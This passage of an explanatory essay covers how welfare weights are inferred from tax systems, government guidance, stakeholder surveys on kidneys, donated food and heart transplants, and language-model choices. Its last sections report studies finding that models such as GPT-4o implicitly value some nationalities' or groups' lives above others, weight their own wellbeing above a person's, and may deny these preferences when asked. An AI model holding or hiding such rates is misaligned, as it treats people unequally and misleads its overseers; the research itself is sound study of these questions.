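Here y is income, and the 1 is the dollar itself. FE(y), the fiscal externality, is the revenue the government loses because people change how much they earn, and it is negative if revenue rises. Suppose the government cuts taxes by $1 for each of 100 people in a high-income band. Some people below the band earn more to reach it, which raises tax revenue by $35. The tax cut then costs $65, so g is 0.65. A similar cut for 100 low earners might cost $115, because some people adjust their earnings to collect more of a wage subsidy, so g for low earners would be 1.15.

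This government could take $1 from a low earner and use the $1.15 it saves to give a high earner about $1.77. It could also do the reverse. If it is content to do neither, it must value $1 for the low earner as much as $1.77 for the high earner. Its welfare weights are therefore proportional to the cost of giving each person $1.

The figures of 1.15 and 0.65 are Hendren's estimates for the bottom and top of the US income distribution. They are based on incomes and tax rates from every US income tax return for 2012, and on earlier research on how people respond to taxes. For most taxpayers, Hendren assumes an elasticity of taxable income of 0.3, meaning that reported income rises by 0.3 per cent when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1 per cent. The weights fall below 1 at an income of about $43,000, and no two weights differ by more than a factor of 2.

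### Weights without a preference behind them

Hendren's weights rise again in the top 1 per cent, as if the government cared more about the very rich than about the upper middle class. The rise disappears if the elasticity for that group is 0.5 instead of 0.3. A modest error in estimating how people respond to taxes can therefore look like favouritism towards the very rich.

The weights also depend on how many people there are at each income. If we ignore people who start or stop working, and any effect of extra income on how much people work, the fiscal externality is

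FE(y) = −ε × τ/(1 − τ) × α(y)

where ε is the elasticity, τ is the tax rate on an extra dollar, and α describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises. In Hendren's data, α is about −1 at the bottom, reaches about 2 near the top, and is about 1.5 at the very top. Suppose that a legislature adopts a flat 30 per cent tax because it is simple, with no view about whose dollars matter more. With an elasticity of 0.3, the method would assign it these weights:

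| Position in the income distribution | α | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1 | 1.13 |
| Near the top | 2 | 0.74 |
| Very top | 1.5 | 0.81 |

Judging by the weights its taxes imply, the legislature would seem to value a poor person's dollar about one and a half times as much as a rich person's and to favor the very rich over the merely rich, though it holds neither view.

Hendren mainly uses the weights as prices, which doesn't require the government to have such views either. On this reading, 1.77 is the rate at which tax changes can turn poor people's dollars into rich people's. The price becomes a value judgment only if we also assume that the government chose its taxes to match its values. Hendren also warns against applying one country's weights to another, since François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro found weights close to zero for the highest earners in France.

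### What Dutch parties seemed to want

The Netherlands offers unusually good data for testing that assumption. Before each election, the main parties send detailed tax and benefit plans to CPB, a government research institute, which calculates their effects. *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016) infers the weights behind the plans of four parties in the 2002 election, from the Socialist Party to the conservative-liberal VVD. The paper uses CPB's estimates of how people respond to taxes, which the parties could expect CPB to apply to their plans.

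The left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties. But all four gave middle-income people much more weight than the working poor. Taken literally, this means that even the Socialists wanted to take a euro from a low-paid worker and give it to someone better off. All four also gave the rich a slightly negative weight, because their top tax rates were so high that lowering them would have raised more revenue. The negative weight depends on how strongly top earners respond to taxes. The version published a year later, *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017), reports weights for the rich close to zero.

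Zoutman and colleagues offer several political explanations. Parties compete for middle-income voters, they avoid extreme positions because they will need coalition partners, and interest groups block reforms. They also found that each party's weights were very close to those implied by the existing tax system. A party that started from the existing rules and changed a few rates would produce this pattern whatever its ideals, so an AI that studied the Socialists' plan to learn their values would have learned mainly about the existing tax system.

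### American weights before and after 1986

Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, applied the method to federal income taxes from 1979 to 2010. With the average weight across the population set at 1 and an assumed elasticity of 0.3, the top 1 per cent of earners had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010. Economists often assume instead that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. On that assumption, a dollar for someone with the top group's average income in 2007, $1,364,000, would count about 4 per cent as much as a dollar for the median family.

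The weight on high earners was much lower in 1980. It rose after the Tax Reform Act of 1986, as the top tax rate on earnings fell from 50 to 28 per cent. Americans may have come to care more about high earners' dollars, or the old 50 per cent rate may have overstated how heavily the government meant to tax high earners, since the reform also removed tax breaks. Under the 2010 weights, Americans would have given up 4.3 per cent of their economic growth over three decades to have everyone's income grow at the same rate. Under the 1980 weights, they would have given up about three times as much.

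Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that at least one of three common beliefs must be wrong:

- Tax policy reflects the public's values.
- The public has a conventional view of how strongly people respond to taxes.
- The public gives very little weight to an extra dollar for the highest earners.

To keep the first and third beliefs, we must suppose that the public thinks the elasticity is between about 1 and 1.4. A major review of the research puts the best estimates between 0.12 and 0.40, and Lockwood and Weinzierl found no evidence that the public thinks the elasticity is much higher than that.

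Polls provide more evidence against the first belief. Most Americans consistently say that high earners should pay more tax, and only a minority think that officials or policies respond to the average citizen. If lobbying explains the gap between these views and actual tax policy, the weights measure how far lobbyists have moved policy. But in a survey by Lockwood and Weinzierl, people's answers about taxing high earners seemed to depend on what information they received first, so the polls aren't conclusive.

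The third belief could also fail if voters base taxes on what people deserve, which the inverse-optimum method cannot represent. Voters who think like the meritocrats in the experiments of Almås and colleagues might keep top tax rates low because they believe high earners deserve their pay. The method would count those low rates as a high weight on rich people's dollars, although these voters may agree that a poor person would benefit more from the money.

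### Weights that governments have written down

The UK government states its weights openly. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the finance ministry's guide to judging public projects, tells officials to calculate a group's welfare weight as

(median income of the population ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. A pound for a group on half the national median counts 2.46 times as much as a pound for a group on the median, and a pound for a group on twice the median counts 0.41 times as much. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted result as well.

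The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly an extra pound becomes less useful to people as their income rises. HM Treasury says it comes from a review of international evidence; it was not inferred from the projects or taxes that past governments chose. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists an estimate of 1.3 by Richard Layard and colleagues, who used surveys of happiness, and one of 1.5 by Ben Groom and David Maddison, but it uses 1.0 to compare costs and benefits over time. The government therefore assumes that an extra pound loses value faster as income rises when it compares rich and poor people today than when it compares people today with richer people in the future.

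The 2026 edition, which uses 1.3, took effect in February. In June, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended 1.25 for both purposes, partly to simplify the guidance. The Treasury commissioned the independent review but kept the right to reject its recommendations.

The 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the US federal guide to analysing regulations, allowed agencies to use weights with an exponent of 1.4, also based on published estimates. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to revoke that revision and bring back the 2003 version, which contains no such formula.

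Small differences between these exponents can change a decision. Suppose a project gives £100 to each of 1,000 households on half the median income and costs each of 1,000 households on the median income £240.

| Exponent | Weight at half the median | Net benefit per pair of households |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | −£140 |
| 1.0 (UK, over time) | 2 | −£40 |
| 1.25 (Freeman and Groom) | 2.38 | −£2 |
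| 1.3 (UK, between income groups) | 2.46 | +£6 |
| 1.4 (US, 2023) | 2.64 | +£24 |

There is also an argument against approving such a project at any of these weights. By Hendren's US estimates, the tax system could give poor households $100 at a cost to other households of less than $200. A project that costs other households $240 to provide the same benefit is then wasteful, because a change in taxes could leave both groups better off than the project would.

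The argument works only if somebody changes the taxes, and Hendren acknowledges that politics may prevent this. An AI that chooses between bus routes can't change taxes. If its designers leave out distributional weights because the tax system is supposed to help the poor, they should check that it will.

A single exponent also omits important choices. *The Green Book* normally counts effects only on UK residents, apart from cases such as overseas aid, so other people usually have a weight of zero. This exclusion matters far more to them than whether the exponent is 1.25 or 1.3. The formula also uses a group's median income, so a poor household in a prosperous group gets a low weight.

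### Why a weight on money is not a comparison rate

As with Mexico's poverty score, a pound may count for more when it goes to Ben than when it goes to Ann because he gains more from it, or because each unit of his utility has more weight. For small amounts,

weight on Ben's pound = weight on Ben's utility × extra utility Ben gets from a pound

In the Treasury's formula, the whole difference comes from the extra utility. If everyone gets the same utility from the same income, the formula's comparison rate between people's utilities is one to one. So the figure of 2.46 doesn't mean that poor people's happiness matters more. A designer who multiplied utilities by 2.46 would count low income twice, and a pound for someone on half the median would count about 6.1 times as much as a pound for someone on the median.

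The weights that economists infer from taxes don't separate the two reasons. Suppose a tax system gives a poor person's dollar 1.77 times the weight of a rich person's, and the rich person has ten times the income. The implied comparison rate depends on how quickly we think an extra dollar loses value as income rises.

| Exponent | Extra utility from a dollar, poor person relative to rich | Units of the poor person's utility that equal one unit of the rich person's |
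|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 1.3 | 20 | 11.3 |

Someone who thinks a dollar is equally useful to everyone would conclude that the tax system favours the poor, but someone who accepts the Treasury's 1.3 would conclude from the same taxes that the system counts a rich person's utility more than eleven times as much as a poor person's.

Income also doesn't reflect differences in need. If Ann and Ben have the same income and live in similar households, the Treasury's formula gives them the same weight, even if Ben has to spend much of his money coping with a disability. An AI that knew about Ben's costs would need to estimate how much more a pound helps him than Ann, but it could do so without changing the rate at which it compares their utilities.

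### Treating an institution's behaviour as evidence

An AI that learned its weights from the US government in 2024 would have got very different results depending on the source it used. If one person had ten times the income of another, a dollar to the poorer person would have counted about 25 times as much under Circular A-4. On Hendren's estimates for 2012, the tax system implied a ratio below 2. This may be because Congress sets taxes by bargaining, whereas officials and economists wrote the circular. Neither ratio is obviously the government's true view.

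Machine learning can imply weights that nobody intended. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that training a model to make as many correct predictions as possible amounts to maximising social welfare on the assumption that every user gains equally from a correct prediction and has equal weight. An economist could infer those weights from the finished model even if its developers only wanted it to be accurate.

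A designer can test whether inferred weights reflect values by checking whether they stay stable when the facts change. For example, if a government with stable values learns that high earners respond less to taxes than it had thought, it should tax them more, which would keep the weights roughly the same. US tax policy does badly on this test. Lockwood and Weinzierl report that the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of how much people's work responds to taxes stayed between 0.1 and 0.4 from 1978 to 2012. Yet the weight on top earners rose sharply during the 1980s, so either values changed or the weights reflected something else.

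The designer can also ask the people who run the institution whether they accept what the weights imply. If Dutch Socialists reject taking money from low-paid workers to help the middle class, that is good evidence that the calculation has not captured their values. An AI that recommends how to spend public money could follow the Treasury's practice of showing results with and without weights, so that the people responsible can see when the outcome depends on the weights.

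## Weights taken from people's judgments on kidneys, donated food and shared money

An AI's designers can ask people how they would divide something and build the answers into the allocation rule, instead of inferring weights from what institutions have done. Researchers have tried this with kidneys, donated food, heart transplants and money in an online game. All four projects produced usable rules, but none measured how one person's utility compares with another's.

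### Which patient should get the kidney

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap, so that Ann's donor gives to Ben and Ben's donor gives to Ann. Software looks for the set of swaps that provides the most transplants, but several sets can provide equally many. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers to break these ties.

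The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first asked 100 people what a kidney policy should consider. Age came up most often, though the researchers had given it as an example, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. They then showed 289 other people 28 pairs of imaginary patients and asked who should get the kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

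The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a patient's chance of being chosen over another is their score divided by the sum of both scores. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer scored 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer scored 0.003.

In simulations of five years of matching, the software found a kidney for about 62 per cent of patients with or without the new tie-break. But with the tie-break, the highest-scoring patients got a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Nearly all the change was among pairs who were already hard to match, because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. The patient descriptions in the survey did not mention blood type.

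Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, because no participant had compared different numbers of patients. If the software had treated the scores as weights, saving one top-scoring patient would have counted for more than saving seven others, one of each remaining kind, whose scores add up to 0.48. The researchers also tried scores between 0.993 and 1 that kept the patients in the same order. Used as weights, these scores would make any two patients outweigh any one, yet the simulated tie-breaks came out almost the same. The survey had established an order of priority, but the sizes of the scores meant very little.

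### Where donated food should go

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often based on convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) spent a year working with the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and food donors to build an algorithm that recommends recipients.

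Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The descriptions covered eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and how long ago the organisation had last received food. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Among those who completed every stage, ten chose to be represented by the fitted model and five by the rule they had written.

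For each donation, all 23 participants' models rank the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, it gives 2 points to a voter's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the third. Nearly all participants wanted some groups to have more say than others. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each one's model had about five times the influence of a recipient organisation's model and eight times that of a donor's.

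The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20 per cent of the donations, up from about 5 per cent under the staff's choices. More food went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. In the design, a member of staff still makes the final choice from a list of twelve.

An AI that learned only from the charity's records would have copied the old skew, which Lee and colleagues put down partly to staff remembering the organisations they had recently served. Asking people also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some volunteers gave the recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member suggested that the charity had been hearing mainly from the people who complained.

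### Comparing whole transplant policies

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* argues that it is a mistake to ask people which patient should get an organ, because the question mixes up what they want a transplant system to achieve with the means of achieving it. Its participants instead compared whole policies by six results: the years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a heart within a year, the transplant rates for patients from poor areas and for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance hearts travel.

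An algorithm chose each question based on the person's earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person. The 26 people who finished came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates. On average, they gave years of life a weight of 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28 and the overall transplant rate 0.12. The transplant rates of the two disadvantaged groups got about 0.1 each, and distance got 0.04.

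The researchers trained a policy to do as well as possible by these averages and tested it in a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of what perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66 per cent for the existing US rules. Most of this improvement didn't depend on the survey, because a rule that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92 per cent. The survey made more difference to who received the hearts. The transplant rate for patients from poor areas was 66.2 per cent under the trained policy and 60.8 per cent under the life-years rule. For hard-to-match patients, the rates were 59.5 and 56.2 per cent.

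### Why averaging needs a common scale

As with any utility scale, doubling every weight on a stakeholder's list changes none of the answers the list predicts, but it would double that person's contribution to an average. The researchers therefore scaled every list to the same geometric length before averaging.

The convention can change which policy ranks highest. Suppose Ann cares only about years of life and Ben cares equally about all six results, each scored from 0 to 100. If their lists of weights are scaled to equal length, one point on years of life counts as much as 3.4 points on any other result in the average. If each list is scaled to add up to 1 instead, it counts as much as 7. A policy that loses one point on years of life and gains five on another result is an improvement under the first convention but not under the second.

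Either way, the convention treats everyone's concern about heart transplants as equally strong overall, so someone waiting for a heart gets no more say than someone with a passing interest. This may be a reasonable way to treat people, but the designers chose it.

The Borda count in the food project uses its own version of this convention, counting every step in a ranking as one point. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option b beats a by 3 points to 2. If c drops out, a and b tie, although both voters still rank a and b as they did before.

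The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who worked on the kidney study, has explored letting people vote on trade-offs directly. In his *Social Choice for Moral AI*, voters say how many gallons of petrol are as bad to use as one bag of rubbish is to produce, and how much cleared forest is as bad as one gallon or one bag. These ratios stay the same when all of a voter's weights double, so nobody has to normalise the weights. But the median answers may contradict each other. In his example, the median answers are that a bag is as bad as 2 gallons, a gallon is as bad as 200 square metres of forest, and a bag is as bad as 300 square metres, although the first two answers imply 400.

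Choosing the consistent set of ratios closest to everyone's answers removes the contradiction. But if we measure closeness by subtraction, the result can depend on whether we measure forest in square metres or square centimetres. Conitzer shows that measuring closeness on a logarithmic scale avoids this. That method still gives every voter an equal say on each ratio, however much they care about forests.

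### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four played an online game for real money. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players decided how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent and was then divided among them according to a rule. After playing ten rounds under each of two rules, they voted on which to use in a final set of rounds.

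The researchers, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, trained neural networks to imitate how people contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to find a rule that won as many simulated votes as possible. They tested the rule on new players, added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

They compared the final rule with three standard rules. To see how the standard rules differ, suppose the richer player puts in 5 of their 10 coins and the three other players each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

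| Standard rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI's rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule was closest to the liberal egalitarian one, because it also rewarded people for how much they gave relative to what they had. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It compensated players who started with fewer coins while penalising those who relied on others' contributions. Where starting amounts were most unequal, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule. It won 47.4 per cent of the vote, and the difference from half could easily be due to chance.

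Koster and colleagues trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid out mainly to the three poorer ones. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and 57.2 per cent of voters preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. The researchers also trained 61 former players to referee and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule beat them with 63.3 per cent of the vote, partly because the referees gave poorer players too little credit for generous contributions.

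The group's later paper, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), reviews uses of the same kind of machine learning to design auctions and tax policies.

### Priorities, popular rules and comparison rates

The kidney scores don't contain a comparison rate because, as with Mexico's poverty score, a group may have priority only because its members gain more. Participants didn't know how many years each patient would gain, so someone who chose the 30-year-old may have valued everyone's extra years equally and expected the younger patient to gain more of them. If a new treatment let 70-year-olds gain just as many years, that participant would stop favouring the younger patient, but their comparison rate would not have changed.

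A rule that wins votes doesn't provide a comparison rate either, because a vote shows which rule a player prefers but not how strongly. A change that gives three players one extra coin each could win by three votes to one whether the fourth player loses 1 coin or 20.

A system trained on votes may still behave as if it had a rate. Suppose one more coin makes a poorer player 4 percentage points more likely to vote for a rule, and a richer player 1 point more likely. To win votes, the system should treat a coin for the poorer player as worth four for the richer one. That ratio measures how much more easily money sways the poorer player's vote. A player who hardly notices the difference between two rules, or who votes on principle, would get a low weight however much the coins mattered to them.

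The weights from the heart study come closer, because they account for how much each result changes. They indicate how many years of life the participants would give up for more transplants among disadvantaged patients. But they compare a policy's results, measured in years, percentages and miles. To turn them into rates between patients, a designer would need to know how much better off each patient would be, on a common scale.

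The voting shares in the food project are the easiest to misread. They reflect how much each group's opinion should count. Donors themselves agreed that theirs should count least, because their part ends when the food leaves their premises, but nobody suggested that harm to a donor matters less than harm to a volunteer.

To measure a comparison rate, researchers would have to vary each person's gain, on an agreed scale, until participants are indifferent about whom to help. The Moral Machine did not include such a test either. The result would still be only the participants' own rate, but an AI could use it to decide what to do when the gains change.

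### The same question on another day

People's answers about who should get a kidney can change within two weeks, though designers who ask only once usually assume they will stay the same. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

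More questions will help if people's answers change because of random slips, but not if people are changing their minds or have no settled view to discover. Pardeshi and colleagues' formula implies that a learner needs about twice as many comparisons when slips make 15 per cent of the answers wrong.

In the food project, some inconsistency seems to have come from people still working out what they thought. One volunteer sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, then decided while writing a scoring rule that size should not matter. The method of asking also affected the answers. One staff member thought about daily operations and stressed travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, but stressed poverty and income when she wrote a rule. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. A man from a recipient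 organisation chose his written rule because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though it agreed with only 76 per cent of his new answers and the fitted model agreed with 90 per cent. An AI that selected whichever model best predicted his answers would have gone against his choice.

Lee and colleagues responded by letting people revise their models and see where the two versions disagreed before choosing one. Freedman and colleagues reversed the patients' on-screen positions for half their participants, which keeps layout from biasing the average but doesn't make any individual more consistent.

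The heart researchers allowed participants to answer that two policies were too close to call, and chose an algorithm that, in simulations, coped well with mistakes. They then tested each person's weights on ten new questions. The weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers exactly, and 91.2 per cent if the researchers ignored misses where the two policies scored nearly the same. Most errors were therefore in close cases, where a mistake matters little by the person's own standards. Participants could also explain their choices in writing, and 13 did. The researchers gave these explanations to language models, but none of the models predicted the new answers better than the simple weights.

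These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers excluded another 22 people who quit the heart survey after about eight questions on average. People with unsettled views may have been more likely to quit.

### Who takes part and who gets outvoted

Participation lets designers ask about cases that have never occurred and hear from people who have no power over the existing decisions. It also lets people rule out considerations that an AI might pick up from past records. Most participants in the kidney study did not think race was an acceptable reason to give a patient priority, so the researchers left it out of the patient descriptions. The researchers warn that subtler forms of bias could remain.

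Asking people for their judgments does not settle who should be asked. The people choosing between 30-year-old and 70-year-old kidney patients were 37 on average, and none was older than 70. The food project did not ask the people who eat the food, although they have the most to lose if the algorithm sends it elsewhere. Lee and colleagues explain that those people rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

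Letting people vote on how much influence each group should have raises the same problem again. The food project's participants did this, and the researchers averaged their suggestions. But the researchers first had to decide whose suggestions to include and how much each should count.

People who are consulted may still not influence the result either. Since 2016, when somebody calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, the county has used software to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county describes community engagement as a priority and points to six meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) compares the official documents with earlier research among affected families. No official document shows that the county considered, or even rejected, the concerns in that research. In the food project, by contrast, participants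 could see how their own group's models had ranked each recommended organisation.

People who take part and are heard may still lose every vote. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They consider this danger smaller in their game, where the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, but elsewhere the minority may also be the group with the least. They suggest adding protections to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected majorities. They also want elected representatives to remain responsible for putting policies into effect. Someone would still have to decide how large a loss to the minority should block a popular rule. That decision requires a rate for comparing the minority's losses with the majority's gains, and the minority could be outvoted on the rate too if the designers set it by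 majority vote.

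## Rates already found in language models

Surveying people about kidneys or food donations takes time, so a designer might want to ask a language model instead. These models learn from human writing, which contains many judgments about who deserves what. If that writing reflects the rates its writers use to compare people, a model may have already learned them. An AI built on the model might then apply those rates even though nobody chose them.

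### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues developed a way to look for such rates. They show a language model two outcomes, ask which implied state of the world it would prefer, and require it to answer "A" or "B". They usually ask each question ten times. They also swap the order of the options, because a model with no preference may answer "A" every time.

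They then fit a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The chance that the language model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and each σ² is 0.5, the language model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

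To find exchange rates, the researchers use outcomes that describe different quantities of the same good, such as the number of people in a country whose lives are saved. For each good they fit the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the quantity, ln is the natural logarithm, b is the utility of a single unit, and a determines how quickly utility rises with quantity. Suppose that the curves for lives in two invented countries are

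Arden: U(N) = 0.5 ln N + 1.0
Belmar: U(N) = 0.5 ln N + 0.2

Saving one person in Arden has a utility of 1.0. Saving N people in Belmar has the same utility when 0.5 ln N + 0.2 = 1.0, so ln N = 1.6 and N is about 5. The exchange rate is about five lives in Belmar for one in Arden.

The rate is the same for any number of lives only because the two curves have the same a. If Belmar's a were 0.4, one life in Arden would match 7.4 in Belmar, but 100 lives in Arden would match more than 2,300. The logarithm also magnifies small errors. With the original curves, raising Belmar's b from 0.2 to 0.4 would cut the rate from 5 to 3.3.

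A logarithmic curve is also a strange way to value lives. If a model with Arden's curve followed expected utility, it would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 1 or 100, even though the coin toss would save about 50 people on average.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The best-known result concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its choices implied that it would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. They also ranked lives in China above lives in the United States, and lives in Pakistan above both. In another comparison, it would trade about 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that asking the same model directly about such preferences may produce a denial.

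As with the Moral Machine, a rate between lives could simply reflect the years people have left, but life expectancy doesn't explain GPT-4o's ranking, since it is lower in Pakistan than in the United States. The researchers also compared the wellbeing of particular individuals in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. This measure comes closer to a comparison rate because it puts everyone's gain in the same unit. GPT-4o's choices gave its own wellbeing more weight than that of a middle-class American.

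GPT-4o's utilities for a range of outcomes stayed similar when the researchers changed superficial features of the questions by translating them into six other languages, introducing typing errors or changing the labels on the options. The answers were therefore not just random noise, but GPT-4o could still have been consistently answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind.

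### What the question measures

The prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", so critics object that it measures how good a piece of news is, not how much a life is worth. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so a report that doctors have saved someone there from it is good news. The same report from the United States could mean that malaria has started to spread there. Someone who values both lives equally could therefore reasonably prefer the news from Nigeria.

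Mazeika replied that the experiment specified a terminal illness, which people get everywhere. The researchers had also tried adding that the patients would otherwise die, in case GPT-4o was accounting for differences in health care. But when one critic reran the experiment and stated that only one of the two groups could be saved, the gaps between countries shrank dramatically. An AI that allocates scarce treatment always faces that kind of choice, so the smaller gaps better indicate what it would do.

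A model's rates may also depend on which answers it is allowed to give. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Bigman and Gray had similarly found that most people treated potential crash victims equally when the survey offered that option.

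Using nationality only to break ties, as the kidney software did with patients' scores, wouldn't give GPT-4o a rate of ten to one, because the model would then save the larger group whenever the numbers differed. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so their result doesn't measure how many lives GPT-4o would give up. It does show that the model's apparent preference between countries can disappear when the model is free not to have one.

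Mazeika has said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, and has compared the difference to that between people's quick and considered judgments. An AI that thinks through each allocation may therefore never act on the rates measured in forced choices, though one that has to answer quickly or with little computation might.

### The same choice in an essay and a Reddit post

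A language model usually has to choose between two outcomes in the middle of some other task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task affects the choice, using more than 1.2 million choices by five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. In one context, the model saw only the question. In the other four, it made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

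In the utilities part of the study, each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes, including preventing a death in one of seven world regions, receiving money and avoiding nuclear war. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But an average of 61 per cent of outcomes per model changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in every context, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. At the median, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, so an outcome worth twice as much as another in one context could be worth nearly five times as much in a different one. The median ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

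The figure of 2.47 covers all pairs of outcomes, not only lives, and it compares utilities instead of numbers of people. It also depends on the zero point, which the researchers set at "no change". Ratios become unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero. If one outcome has a utility of 2 and the other moves from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio falls from 20 to 10. This may explain some of the most extreme shifts, which exceeded a factor of 20 for about one pair in ten. The rate between human lives and large sums of money was steadier, but it still shifted by a factor of about 1.9.

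Some of these changes would matter in practice. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video-blog script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Human norms also vary with context, and Binmore would expect a cousin and a stranger to have different social indices. But in this experiment the people at risk were the same every time, and only the kind of writing changed. The models may have been predicting what readers of an essay or a Reddit post would expect. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. In either case, a designer can't safely measure a rate with bare questions and then rely on it in a different task.

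### Newer models

An independent rerun of the forced-choice method in 2025 also found large gaps in the weight newer models give different groups' lives. GPT-5 gave most racial groups almost equal weight, but gave white people about a twentieth as much. Grok 4 Fast gave nearly equal weight to people of every race and sex.

Among categories related to immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two terms describe largely the same people. A rate that changes with the term a user types can't be a rate for comparing the people themselves. The model may have learned how approving or hostile writers tend to be when they use each term.

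The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks people, companies and countries. It covers models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers report clear differences in whom the models favour and trust.

However, the dashboard doesn't show how these models compare lives. One of its questions, for instance, is which of two countries the model would rather see gain influence. The researchers score the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, so, as in the kidney study, the scores give an order of priority, not a rate between people. They also discard refusals, so the score of a model that usually declined to choose would be based only on the few times it did.

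### How models and people divide things

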